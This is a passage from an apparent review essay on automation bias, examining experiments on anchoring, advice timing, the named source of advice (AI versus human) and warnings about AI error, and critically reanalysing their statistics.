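Buçinca and colleagues offered prizes worth an average of about three and a half cents to each of their 260 participants. When pay is fixed, a participant who accepts every suggestion finishes sooner and earns the same, so high overreliance in such an experiment may show only that people respond sensibly when nothing is at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that studies may get different results depending on whether they pay crowdworkers a bonus, and their fourth experiment is the best evidence for this.

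Some online participants don't try. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 participants, who in more than 55% of the questions had chosen to replace an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. The remaining participants had at least looked at the photographs, but careless people who happened to choose ingredients that were on the plate would have stayed in.

Beck and colleagues think their participants were already working hard. Some sent messages saying how motivated they were, and many spent longer on each table than the researchers had expected. Accuracy also varied widely from table to table, which would not have happened if people had clicked the same answer throughout. These are fair points, but they apply to the average participant, and overreliance may be concentrated among those who worked less hard.

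Low stakes can't explain all of the earlier results, because the professional pilots who shut down an engine against their own rule were doing the work they were trained for. Studies of explainable AI disagree about whether automation bias occurs at all, which Ziadeh and Knoche attribute to tasks without a realistic context and too little testing with the people who would use the systems. A clinic or cockpit has higher stakes than a maze, but checking there also competes with other urgent work. Experiments with paid online participants could therefore overstate or understate how often professionals follow wrong advice, depending on which difference matters more.

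## Experiments that change when the advice appears

The anchoring account makes the most specific prediction about timing. If people start from the first answer they see and adjust too little, wrong advice should do more harm when it comes before their own judgement than after. The cognitive forcing interface that made people decide first couldn't separate this effect from the effect of effort. A fair test also needs a definition of anchoring that fits advice, and most definitions fit arbitrary numbers better.

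### Arbitrary numbers and useful advice

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, then asked them to estimate it. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The 55-point difference on the wheel therefore moved the estimates by 20 points, about 36% of that difference. The wheel's number gave no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards it was an error.

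Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, contrasts the wheel with starting points that carry information. For example, someone pricing a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. They go wrong only if they adjust too little for the extra bedroom.

Advice from an aid that is usually right is informative, like the neighbour's price and unlike the number on the wheel, so people who move towards it are biased only if they move further than its accuracy justifies.

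### A formula for biased updating

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tried to make the idea of too much weight precise. Their participants predicted whether a student would pass or fail a class, using facts about the student and an AI's prediction. The model describes how a person might combine the two, and in the form of odds it is:

odds of passing = (record ratio)^α × (advice ratio)^β × (prior ratio)^γ

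The record ratio is how many times more likely a record like this one is for a student who will pass than for one who will fail. The advice ratio is the same comparison for the AI's prediction, and the prior ratio is the odds of passing before anyone looks at the record. When all three exponents are 1, this is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief from new evidence. An exponent above 1 exaggerates the effect of its ratio, and an exponent between 0 and 1 weakens it.

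Rastogi and colleagues use the exponents to describe different biases. A β above 1 represents anchoring bias, in which people give too much weight to the AI's prediction. A γ above 1 represents confirmation bias, in which they give too much weight to what they already believed. A distorted α represents people picking out the parts of the record that suit them. A β below −1 represents an effect in which weak support for an answer pushes people towards the opposite one.

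Suppose a student's record is three times as likely for someone who fails as for someone who passes, passing and failing were equally likely beforehand, and the AI predicts a pass. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the advice ratio is 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. With every exponent at 1, the odds of passing are 1/3 × 5.7 = 1.9, a 65% chance, so an unbiased person should side with the AI. If the AI is right only 58.3% of the time, the advice ratio is 1.4 and the chance of passing is about 32%, so an unbiased person should overrule it. Someone who knew the AI's true accuracy would follow it in this case only if their β were above about 3.3.

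An unbiased person who believes the AI is 85% accurate will make exactly the same choices as a biased person (β of about 5.2) who knows it is 58.3% accurate. Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by whether people agreed with the AI, so their measure cannot distinguish the two.

### Extra time with the advice in view

In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 online workers practised on the cases of 15 students. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure. In the test, the AI was right about only 58.3% of the 36 students, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its correct predictions. They expected the workers to know enough to disagree with these eight.

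In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, participants saw the prediction from the start, had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student, and couldn't move on early. They disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The estimated increase in disagreement was about one percentage point for each extra second, with a 95% range of 0.1 to 1.8.

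This comes close to testing the effect of extra time alone, because people gained nothing by answering quickly and the advice stayed on the screen throughout. But as with other tests of time pressure, effort and attention could explain the result as well as anchoring could.

In the second experiment, 479 people judged 40 students. The AI used seven facts about each student, and participants saw three more, which gave them a chance to correct it. The AI was about 60% accurate, but participants were again told it was 85% accurate. Rastogi and colleagues called the AI unsure when its estimated chance of being right was below 75%. The last column covers students for whom the AI was both unsure and wrong.

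| Group | Seconds per student | Correct, all students | Correct, AI unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | About 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 25 if unsure, 10 if not | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and told when the AI was unsure | 25 if unsure, 10 if not | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Wrong advice clearly did harm. But overall accuracy was nearly the same in every group, so correct advice must have helped about as much as wrong advice hurt. The figures imply that people working alone were right on about 70% of the cases the AI got right and about 50% of the cases it got wrong, so advice could either raise or lower their accuracy.

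When the AI was unsure and wrong, people given 25 seconds were right about as often as people given 18. Based on the first experiment's estimate, the extra time should have raised their accuracy by about seven points. Telling people that the AI was unsure did help, but no group was told this without also getting the extra time, so Rastogi and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from the label and how much from the time.

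### Is this anchoring bias?

Collins argues that it was reasonable for participants to follow the AI unless there was a clear reason not to, because they had heard that it was 85% accurate and had watched it perform that well in practice. He is reluctant to call people biased for believing information that the experimenters designed to mislead them. He also points out that we can't tell from people's disagreement with the AI whether they adjusted away from its answer or deferred to it until something looked wrong.

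The eight reversed predictions allow a rough check of his argument. Rastogi and colleagues chose students for whom the AI had originally been 60% to 80% confident. If that confidence was about right, the facts favoured the true answer by odds of between 1.5 and 4 to 1. Participants were told that the AI was 85% accurate, which implies odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of the reversed answer. Under the formula with every exponent set to 1, someone who believed that claim should have accepted all eight reversed predictions. People rejected about half of them, even with only ten seconds, so they gave the AI too little weight given what they had been told.

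The comparison with the formula is unfair to participants because the formula treats the record and the AI's prediction as separate evidence, but in this experiment the AI worked from facts that participants could also see. An AI that contradicts a record it has read is less informative than one with its own sources, so the advice deserved less weight than the formula gives it. Participants may have sensed this, or they may just have trusted their own reading of the record.

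So Collins is right that these experiments don't establish a bias, but they do show that wrong advice pulls people away from answers they would otherwise have got right. He also suggests that the usual problem is too little anchoring. He cites a review by Vaccaro and others (2024) of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, except on creative tasks. That supports him where the aid is much better than the person. But in the second experiment the AI was only about as good as the participants, and it was right only about half the time on the students it was unsure about.

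### Advice that people know is useless

A cleaner test uses advice that people know to be worthless, so they should give it no weight. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt ran four such experiments in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*. They used the standard design for studying advice, in which people (the judges) answer before seeing the advice (*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*). The researchers introduced the advice as useless, but the judges still moved their estimates towards it. This shift remained after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of the advice.

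This is the best evidence that advice can act as an anchor in the original sense. It also suggests that having one's own answer does not fully protect against wrong advice.

Schultze and colleagues challenge the common finding that people use advice less than its quality deserves, arguing that people overuse low-quality advice. Both can be true, since someone who moved a third of the way towards any advice would use excellent advice too little and useless advice too much. The same people could therefore show a real anchoring effect and still fit Collins's complaint about insufficient anchoring.

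Rastogi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Springer and others in which people trusted random predictions that the researchers had described as accurate. That was a different test, because the participants had a reason to believe the predictions. The result therefore fits the authority account, or ordinary trust in an experimenter, at least as well as it fits anchoring.

### Pathologists' estimates

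Advice in clinical work is rarely worthless, so the right weight to give it is usually between 0 and 1. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed data from the 28 pathology experts who had sometimes replaced a correct assessment with the AI's wrong one, and measured anchoring separately.

Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

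Rosbach and colleagues scored each estimate of the tumour cell percentage as right or wrong. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so an estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. The researchers counted automation bias when an expert's estimate moved from the correct side to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong estimate from the AI. The automation bias rate was about 7%.

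In the calculation used to measure anchoring, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 in the final estimate, and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44.

The same shift toward the AI's estimate can count as automation bias in one case and not in another. Suppose the true figure is 20%, and an expert first says 22% but changes it to 30% after the AI says 40%. The expert has moved 44% of the way to the AI's estimate and crossed the 25% threshold, so this counts as automation bias. If the true figure is 50%, and the expert goes from 52% to 60% after the AI says 70%, the shift is just as large but doesn't count, because every number is above 25%. The 7% rate therefore depends heavily on how many images were near the threshold.

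Rosbach and colleagues describe a weight of 0.44 as moderate anchoring. Whether that is too much weight depends on how accurate the AI was. The AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234, so the two were about equally accurate, and the best weight was probably close to 0.5. With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, though some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the AI always came in the second round.

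The experts seemed to tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than they had been, and 0.30 when it was further away. But these weights are hard to trust because no group repeated the task without the AI. An expert who badly misjudged an image the first time would probably do better the second time without help, and the calculation would count the resulting move towards an accurate AI as taking its advice. This probably inflates the 0.74 most. The 0.30 is better evidence that bad advice influenced the experts, because a better second look would seldom have brought them closer to an AI that was further from the truth.

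Automation bias occurred in 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a sign that time pressure made the errors more severe, but with so few cases, a gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five even if the countdown had no effect.

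The weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown. A second measure of reliance, which runs from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But that measure doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it. An expert who first answered 30%, saw the AI's answer of 50% and then went down to 25% would score 0.17.

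Even if the increase is real, effort explains it as well as anchoring does. The increase could also reflect good judgement, because the experts were less accurate alone when they had only ten seconds. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less.

Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. But in the cockpit studies, experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems when the aid gave no warning, so experience doesn't seem to affect reliance the same way in every setting.

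### Judging before or after the advice

The most direct tests of timing give everyone the same evidence and advice and change only the order. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) bases its test on RisCanvi, a system that officials in Catalonia use to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. The officials see the system's assessment first, then confirm or modify it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

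In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven testimonies that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the testimonies. Half of the participants first confirmed or modified the AI's rating, then gave their own judgement with the AI no longer on the screen. The other half gave their own judgement first, then confirmed or modified the AI's rating. Participants could rate the probability as high, medium or low. The table shows how many gave the correct rating in the case where the AI was wrong.

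| | AI first | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with the AI off the screen | 36.8% (after seeing the AI) | 66.2% (before seeing the AI) |
| Confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |

The first row shows that wrong advice kept doing harm after it left the screen. In the second row, which is the one that matters for a real decision, the advantage of judging first had mostly disappeared. The remaining nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

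Only ten of the 74 people who had judged first ended up with the AI's rating. Another 32 were wrong because they chose "medium". Most of the errors therefore came from people who moved halfway to the AI's rating, and a count of those who accepted its answer would miss them. Anchoring predicts this halfway movement, but it is also a reasonable response when witnesses conflict with a system and people haven't been told how accurate the system is.

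Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people, nine cases, clearer testimonies and a scale from 0 to 100 for people's own judgements. When the AI was wrong, people who had already seen its rating rated innocent-looking defendants 28, compared with 18 for people who judged first. They rated guilty-looking defendants 71, compared with 80. If the AI's "high" and "low" meant roughly 80 and 18, the advice moved people about 15% of the way towards the AI's rating. Answers were more spread out among people who had seen the AI's rating first, which suggests that some moved a long way and others hardly at all.

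The order again made no difference once everyone had seen the AI's ratings. About 30% of each group correctly changed the AI's rating in all three cases where it was wrong.

In the first experiment, correct advice helped people who saw it before judging. Of these people, 63% got both of the other cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first. This advantage disappeared in the second experiment, probably because the testimonies were clear enough for people to judge without advice.

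Other studies are just as mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier work in which people who saw the AI's advice first were faster and more confident, while people who judged first followed its mistakes less. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and were most accurate when they gave an estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In a similar experiment, Fogliato and others found no anchoring and no difference in accuracy.

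In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray, and the others had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed a provisional finding when the AI disagreed, and they rated the AI as less useful.

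The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its advice at once were only marginally more accurate overall than those who first gave their own answers, because they also accepted more of its mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues chose X-rays on which earlier experts had disagreed and treated the majority view as correct, so some of the answers they counted as AI mistakes may have been defensible.

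### What the order cannot separate

People who do worse after seeing wrong advice first may have anchored on it, or they may have searched the evidence less because they already had an answer. The radiologists who saw the AI's findings beside the X-ray could have done either. The legal experiments are more informative because everyone read the testimonies before seeing the AI's rating. The rating couldn't have led them to skip the testimonies, though some may have read passively and put off thinking until they had to answer. Reduced search is therefore a less likely explanation for the rating's influence, but people may still have anchored on it or sensibly updated their judgment in response to it.

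When people judge a case before seeing the advice, commitment to their own answer may also explain their final decision. The radiologists who kept their provisional findings may have anchored on them or been unwilling to admit a mistake. Fogliato and colleagues cite work by Kirkebøen and others in which people who reversed a decision regretted the outcome more, even when reversing had improved it.

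Effort could explain the same behaviour. To revise a finding, radiologists had to reopen a finished analysis, and each X-ray had 33 findings. So an experiment in which people stick to their first answers despite better advice doesn't cleanly test anchoring.

A design with more groups could separate these explanations. One group would study the evidence for a fixed time and then see the advice. A second would do the same but record an answer before seeing the advice. Both would have the same chance to search, so any difference between them would come from having formed or committed to an answer. A third group could start from someone else's answer. If they kept it as firmly as the second group kept their own, anchoring would be the better explanation; if they gave it up more easily, commitment would be. In some cases, participants could then be given advice they know is random, to show how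 much of the remaining influence does not depend on believing the advice might be right.

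## Experiments that change only the named source of the advice

People who drift towards advice they know to be worthless can't be doing so because they trust the adviser. To find out how much trust adds, researchers keep the advice the same and change only its named source. For example, they randomly tell some people that a colleague recommended rejecting a job applicant and tell others that a computer program did. If the two groups behave differently, the difference must come from what they think of colleagues and programs.

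Suppose 20 people in 100 misjudge a case when they work alone, 45 do when a colleague gives them wrong advice, and 55 do when the same advice is said to come from a program. The wrong advice then accounts for 25 of the additional errors, and naming a program instead of a colleague as the source accounts for the other 10. If the program's figure were also 45, the additional errors would be explained by people following advice from either source.

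But equal figures would not quite refute the authority account, because people who think the program and the colleague are equally competent have no reason to treat them differently. So an experimenter also needs to ask people what they think of each source. A label can change more than perceived competence, too. Dzindolet's students more often felt morally obliged to rely on themselves when their aid was a person.

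### Early comparisons

In 1998, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga found early evidence of the belief behind the authority account. They gave people the same arguments, attributed to either a human adviser or an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. People thought the expert system was more objective and rational. Dzindolet's students similarly expected far fewer errors from a computer than from a person. But neither result shows that people act on this belief when the advice is wrong.

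In 2019, Logg and colleagues measured the weight of advice and found that people moved further towards the same numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. They called this algorithm appreciation, in contrast to algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 term for relying less on an algorithm than on a person.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, review the experiments that followed, which had mixed results. Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people avoid algorithms more in tasks that seem subjective. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found people readier to use advice labelled as an AI's than identical advice labelled as their peers', while Zheng and colleagues (2025) found no consistent preference in numerical estimates. Larkin and colleagues (2022) found that people changed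 their decisions more in response to human advice than AI advice when the humans were experts in medicine or finance. The results may depend largely on who the human adviser is.

### Wrong advice from a colleague or a program

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, tested the effect of the advice's named source in a hiring task. Each participant played a recruiter and had up to 45 seconds to read each of 16 two-page CVs and decide whether the applicant met a list of criteria. Half of the applicants met them. One group worked without advice. The others saw the result of a pre-screening, which was correct for three-quarters of the CVs.

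For some, the pre-screener was Julia Schmid, a colleague who had recently joined the company as a recruiter. For others, it was AI-Hire, software that the company had recently introduced. Neither source gave reasons, so the AI's advice carried no explanation that Ms Schmid's lacked. Cecil and colleagues added explanations only in three later experiments, which had no human adviser. (The explanations did not help people reject wrong advice.)

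The first experiment had 370 students, and the second had 242 people who worked in human resources. Cecil and colleagues report that the students' odds of a correct decision were 1.35 times as high when the advice was said to come from a human, and they interpret this as a slight tendency towards algorithm aversion. But because of how they set up their statistical model, this ratio applies only when the advice was wrong. The model's estimates imply the following rates of correct decisions.

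| | Students, AI label | Students, colleague label | HR staff, AI label | HR staff, colleague label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | 55% | 62% | 55% | 58% |
| Advice right | 74% | 76% | 75% | 72% |

Students therefore followed wrong advice about 45% of the time when it was attributed to the AI and 38% when it was attributed to Ms Schmid. This looks like deference to the AI rather than aversion to it. Students were right about 68% of the time without advice, so wrong advice lowered their accuracy by roughly six points when attributed to a colleague and roughly 13 when attributed to the AI. On these figures, the AI label would account for about half of the 13-point drop. Among the HR staff, it would account for about a quarter of the drop.

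But deference should also have made students follow the AI more when it was right, and they didn't. Overall, they followed advice from each source about two-thirds of the time, but they were worse at telling good advice from bad when it was labeled as coming from an AI. Perhaps students read the CVs less carefully when they thought software had already reviewed them, but the experiment didn't record how they read.

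The label effect may also be due to chance. In the student experiment, it was no longer significant once Cecil and colleagues adjusted for things like attitudes to AI and work experience. Because the labels were assigned at random, this adjustment should seldom remove a solid effect. The three-point gap among the HR staff was not significant either. Combining the two experiments without adjustment gives a gap of five or six points on wrong advice. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so this is only limited evidence for a small effect.

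Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found an even smaller effect of the named source. They showed 295 online participants 80 faces, half photographs of real people and half synthetic, each with a "prediction" attributed to either humans or an AI. The researchers made up the predictions, and half were wrong.

People agreed with the wrong predictions on an average of 17.9 faces out of 40 under the AI label and 16.7 under the human label. The difference is compatible with anything from slightly more agreement under the human label to agreement on nearly three more faces under the AI label. Agreement with correct predictions was almost the same under the two labels (30.5 and 30.2, respectively), as was overall accuracy (66% and 67%).

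Participants agreed with the guidance much more often when it was right, and Pearson and colleagues conclude from this that they used it strategically. But people who ignored the guidance would have shown the same pattern. In an earlier study, people without guidance judged these faces correctly 67% of the time. At that rate, they would agree with about 27 of 40 correct predictions and about 13 of 40 wrong ones without seeing any of them. The averages across both labels were 30.3 and 17.3. So the guidance raised agreement by roughly four faces in 40 whether it was right or wrong, and there is no sign that people could tell right predictions from wrong ones.

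In their abstract, Pearson and colleagues report that, among participants with AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among those with human guidance, trust in people made no difference. They suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people. This fits the authority account, but the experiment did not assign people's attitudes, and people who like AI may be worse at spotting synthetic faces for some other reason.

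### ChatGPT against students and linguists

Fu and Hanaki's own experiment found the largest advantage for machine advice. They asked 87 students in Osaka to read 30 Japanese news articles and estimate how much of each a person had written; an older language model had written the rest. After a first estimate, each student saw advice from ChatGPT or from another student, then gave a final estimate. Students earned more money for accurate estimates, so they had a reason to use the advice well.

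The average weight of advice was 0.59 for ChatGPT and 0.33 for fellow students. The advice really did come from the two sources, so its content differed between the groups along with the label, and the experiment doesn't isolate the label's effect. The two sources were about equally accurate on average, though. Both scored 0.72 on a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate, slightly better than the 0.71 for the students' own first estimates.

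If the errors were independent, the best weight for either source was about 0.5. Students gave ChatGPT slightly too much weight and their peers much too little. Most of the mistake was in under-using their peers' advice, so comparing only the two weights could exaggerate how much people over-trust machines.

A 2025 follow-up by Fu and Hanaki, with 133 students, added advice from linguists. The students gave a weight of 0.55 to the linguists' advice, 0.51 to ChatGPT's and 0.32 to that of students from earlier sessions. The linguists got the most weight even though their estimates were the least accurate of the three, scoring only 0.69. The students didn't know that the linguists hadn't been paid for accuracy. This pattern fits deference to authority, but to the authority of a human profession.

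The weight on ChatGPT had also fallen from 0.59 in the main experiment, most likely because students had more experience with these tools by 2025. They reported using ChatGPT on many more days a week than the earlier participants had. If so, the strength of a label effect depends on when it is measured, and results from the 1990s about expert systems may not describe what people think of computers now.

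### Ratings of the same text

In several recent studies, people judge advice but are not asked to use it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two experiments of this kind with 2,280 people. Participants read four short exchanges in which a patient asked about a topic such as acid reflux or giving up smoking and got a reply. ChatGPT had drafted the replies, and a doctor had edited and checked them. A label attributed the replies to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI.

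People rated the replies as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even if it also named a doctor. They found the text equally easy to understand under every label. In the second experiment, they were also modestly less willing to follow the advice when the label mentioned AI, by about a third of a standard deviation.

At the end of that experiment, each participant could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. About 19% saved it when the platform offered doctors, 18.5% when it offered an AI and 23% when it offered both. If the AI label had reduced saving as much as it reduced stated willingness, only about 12% would have saved the AI link. So the label seems to have affected what people said more than what they did. Saving a link is weak evidence that someone would follow the advice, though, because it takes little effort and a person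 who would never take medical advice from a chatbot might still be curious to try one.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, asked 1,502 American adults to rate health advice attributed to a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants found the human nurse's advice the most credible. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered as much as the source, and sometimes more. Participants found advice to go to hospital with chest discomfort more credible than advice to treat it as acid reflux, although both were correct for the cases described.

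Compared with other participants, people who were sceptical of medicine thought the AI nurse was more competent and the human nurse less competent. A single average for "trust in machines" would not show this sort of difference.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 participants rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Everyone read the same comments, but the stated author varied.

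| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| A human | 3.35 |
| A human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| An AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| An AI | 2.53 |
| No author given | 2.40 |

Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. The human label made people more lenient, but only towards bad arguments. The AI label made them no harsher than no label at all, so calling this a prejudice against AI would be misleading. Participants also spent less time on the session when the stated author was a human or a human with AI assistance (about 25 minutes against 28).

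Nahar and colleagues suggest that people judged those comments more by the named source than by the argument. The authority account proposes the same mechanism for machines, although here it favoured people. However, comments on a news site aren't advice, and nobody in this experiment had to make a decision based on them.

### Judging advice and acting on it

The studies so far suggest that people rate human sources more highly but act on a machine's advice about as readily as a human's. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found nearly the opposite. According to the summary in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, decision-makers, who have to choose whether to accept advice, generally preferred human advice, while bystanders, who only evaluate it, showed no significant preference.

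The disagreement is smaller than it looks, partly because in the meta-analysis the preference for humans also weakened when a decision felt remote or had little personal relevance. Sorting CVs for an imaginary company and judging strangers' faces are both remote, so it isn't surprising that the human label had little effect there. Remoteness doesn't explain why Reis's participants still preferred the doctor, since they were reading other people's consultations.

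The table sorts the newer results by what the researchers measured, and names the human in each comparison.

| Outcome | Study | The human source | Which source did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Reis and colleagues | Doctor | Human |
| Ratings | Landrum and colleagues | Registered nurse | Human |
| Ratings | Nahar and colleagues | Unnamed commenter | Human, for flawed arguments |
| Saving a link | Reis and colleagues | Doctor | No clear difference |
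| Decisions | Cecil and colleagues | New colleague | No clear difference, perhaps more errors with the AI |
| Decisions | Pearson and colleagues | Unnamed people | No clear difference |
| Weight of advice | Fu and Hanaki | Fellow students | Machine |
| Weight of advice | Fu and Hanaki | Linguists | Human, slightly |

Most of the ratings compare the machine with a medical professional, while the decisions compare it with a novice or a stranger. A preference for qualified people could therefore produce much of the apparent gap between ratings and behaviour. The 2024 medical study is the exception, because the same participants gave ratings and had a chance to click, but clicking was only loosely connected to following advice.

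Another reason to be careful with ratings as evidence about automation bias is that they compare sources with each other. Someone can honestly rate a doctor as more trustworthy than a chatbot and still accept the chatbot's answer when no doctor is available. Whether people follow wrong advice depends on how the available source compares with their own judgement, which is closer to the amended authority hypothesis that Dzindolet and colleagues proposed.

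### What people assume about reliability

None of these experiments told participants that the two sources were equally accurate. Cecil and colleagues made both the recruiter and the software new to the company, but people could still guess that one was better than the other. Changing the label therefore changes both the source's identity and the accuracy people assume it has.

People's guesses can be quite reasonable when they aren't told how accurate a source is. Someone who has seen software outperform novices at similar tasks should give its advice more weight than a stranger's, and an expert's advice more weight than either. The results with students and linguists roughly fit this pattern, and Fu and Hanaki found that people relied more on the sources they expected to be accurate. The authority account describes a bias only if people are wrong about the accuracy of machines, or if they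 give machines more weight than the accuracy they assume would justify.

To test whether people give a machine's advice extra weight beyond its assumed accuracy, an experiment would need to give the machine and a person the same record, such as 15 right answers out of the last 20. If people still followed the machine more, assumed accuracy couldn't be the reason. They might think its errors are less arbitrary, or feel that following a system is easier to defend than following a colleague. Skitka's scenarios stated reliability, but the alternative to the computer was a set of gauges, not a person.

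Without that experiment, the broad form of the authority account, that people defer to machines because they are machines, has little support. Wrong advice from people also misleads, and in the face experiment it did so almost as often. A narrower version is still consistent with the results: people defer to whatever source they think knows best, which is sometimes a machine. These studies used a fixed verdict or a fixed text. Experiments that vary the writing style as well as the label, or let people question a live adviser, could give a different answer, because people may trust a fluent or patient machine more than they would from its label alone.

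### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, varied the warning instead of the named source. Everyone got the same advice from an AI, but only some people were told beforehand that it could be wrong. Participants imagined that they were clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. The AI's answer appeared above each picture. It was wrong on ten of the 60 pictures, and those ten all had the same 60–40 split of colours.

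In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. On the samples where the AI was wrong, students told "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time, those told "80% correct" 20%, and those told nothing 29%. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the AI's errors protects people better than stressing its accuracy. But the two groups given a figure did not differ significantly. The only clear gap was between the students told "20% wrong" and those told nothing, in the second half of the assisted trials. Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song in which either wording made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations than giving no figure.

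The next two experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table gives participants' error rates on the samples where the AI was wrong, measured while they still had its advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Warned | Not warned | Never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 198 | 17% | 30% | – |
| Third | 243 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The same two-sentence message seemed to reduce mistakes a good deal in one experiment and hardly at all in the other. Participants varied enough that the two results are compatible, and pooling them gives a reduction of about nine percentage points. That is a worthwhile gain from such a short message, but most of the problem remains, because people who never saw the AI's advice almost never made these mistakes.

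That 4% is also a problem for the simplest effort explanation, because the task was easy and the evidence was in plain view right below the advice. The authority and anchoring explanations both predict that errors will persist even then. But reading one word takes less effort than judging a mixture of colours 60 times, and participants in these two experiments earned about £1.30 however well they did, so some may have just copied the answers.

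Vicente and Matute then had everyone sort 25 more samples without the AI. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI without a warning still made its particular mistake 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had the AI. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was again not significant, though Vicente and Matute take the results as evidence that the warning protects people from picking up an AI's bias.

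A warning doesn't cleanly test the authority account, even when it works. It may lower people's opinion of the machine, but it also makes them think an error is more likely, which on the effort account gives them more reason to check. Participants' answers afterwards give some evidence of whether the warning changed these beliefs. In the second experiment, participants who had noticed errors put the AI's error rate at 24% if they had read the warning and 21% if they hadn't. In the third, the figures were 20% and 19%, and trust in medical AI was nearly the same in the two groups (6.2 and 6.3 on a nine-point scale).

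In the first experiment, the students who had heard nothing about the AI's accuracy gave the best estimate of its error rate, 22% when the true rate was 17%, but followed its wrong advice most often. Those who had read "80% correct" thought it was wrong 35% of the time, more than any other group, yet made more errors than those who had read "20% wrong". The students had all seen 60 recommendations before giving these estimates, so experience may have overridden what the message first led them to believe. But if the warnings didn't make people think the AI was much less accurate, they may have worked mainly by reminding them to look at the cells.

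## Experiments that change who is answerable for the outcome

A warning that an AI makes mistakes changes what people expect of the machine. Employers and lawmakers often also try to change what people expect of themselves, by telling them that the decision is theirs and that they may have to defend it. The responsibility account predicts that this will make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but the account covers three things that researchers often treat as one.

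A pharmacist who approves prescriptions after software has screened them for dangerous combinations may feel less responsible for a missed combination because the software missed it too. If that feeling makes her careless, reminding her that she is responsible for the approval should make her check more.

People using automated advice may also loaf, as they do in groups, because the software seems like a colleague who has already done the work. They can loaf without feeling less responsible. Loafing should increase as the software improves and their own effort seems less needed, and decrease if someone records what each person catches and misses.

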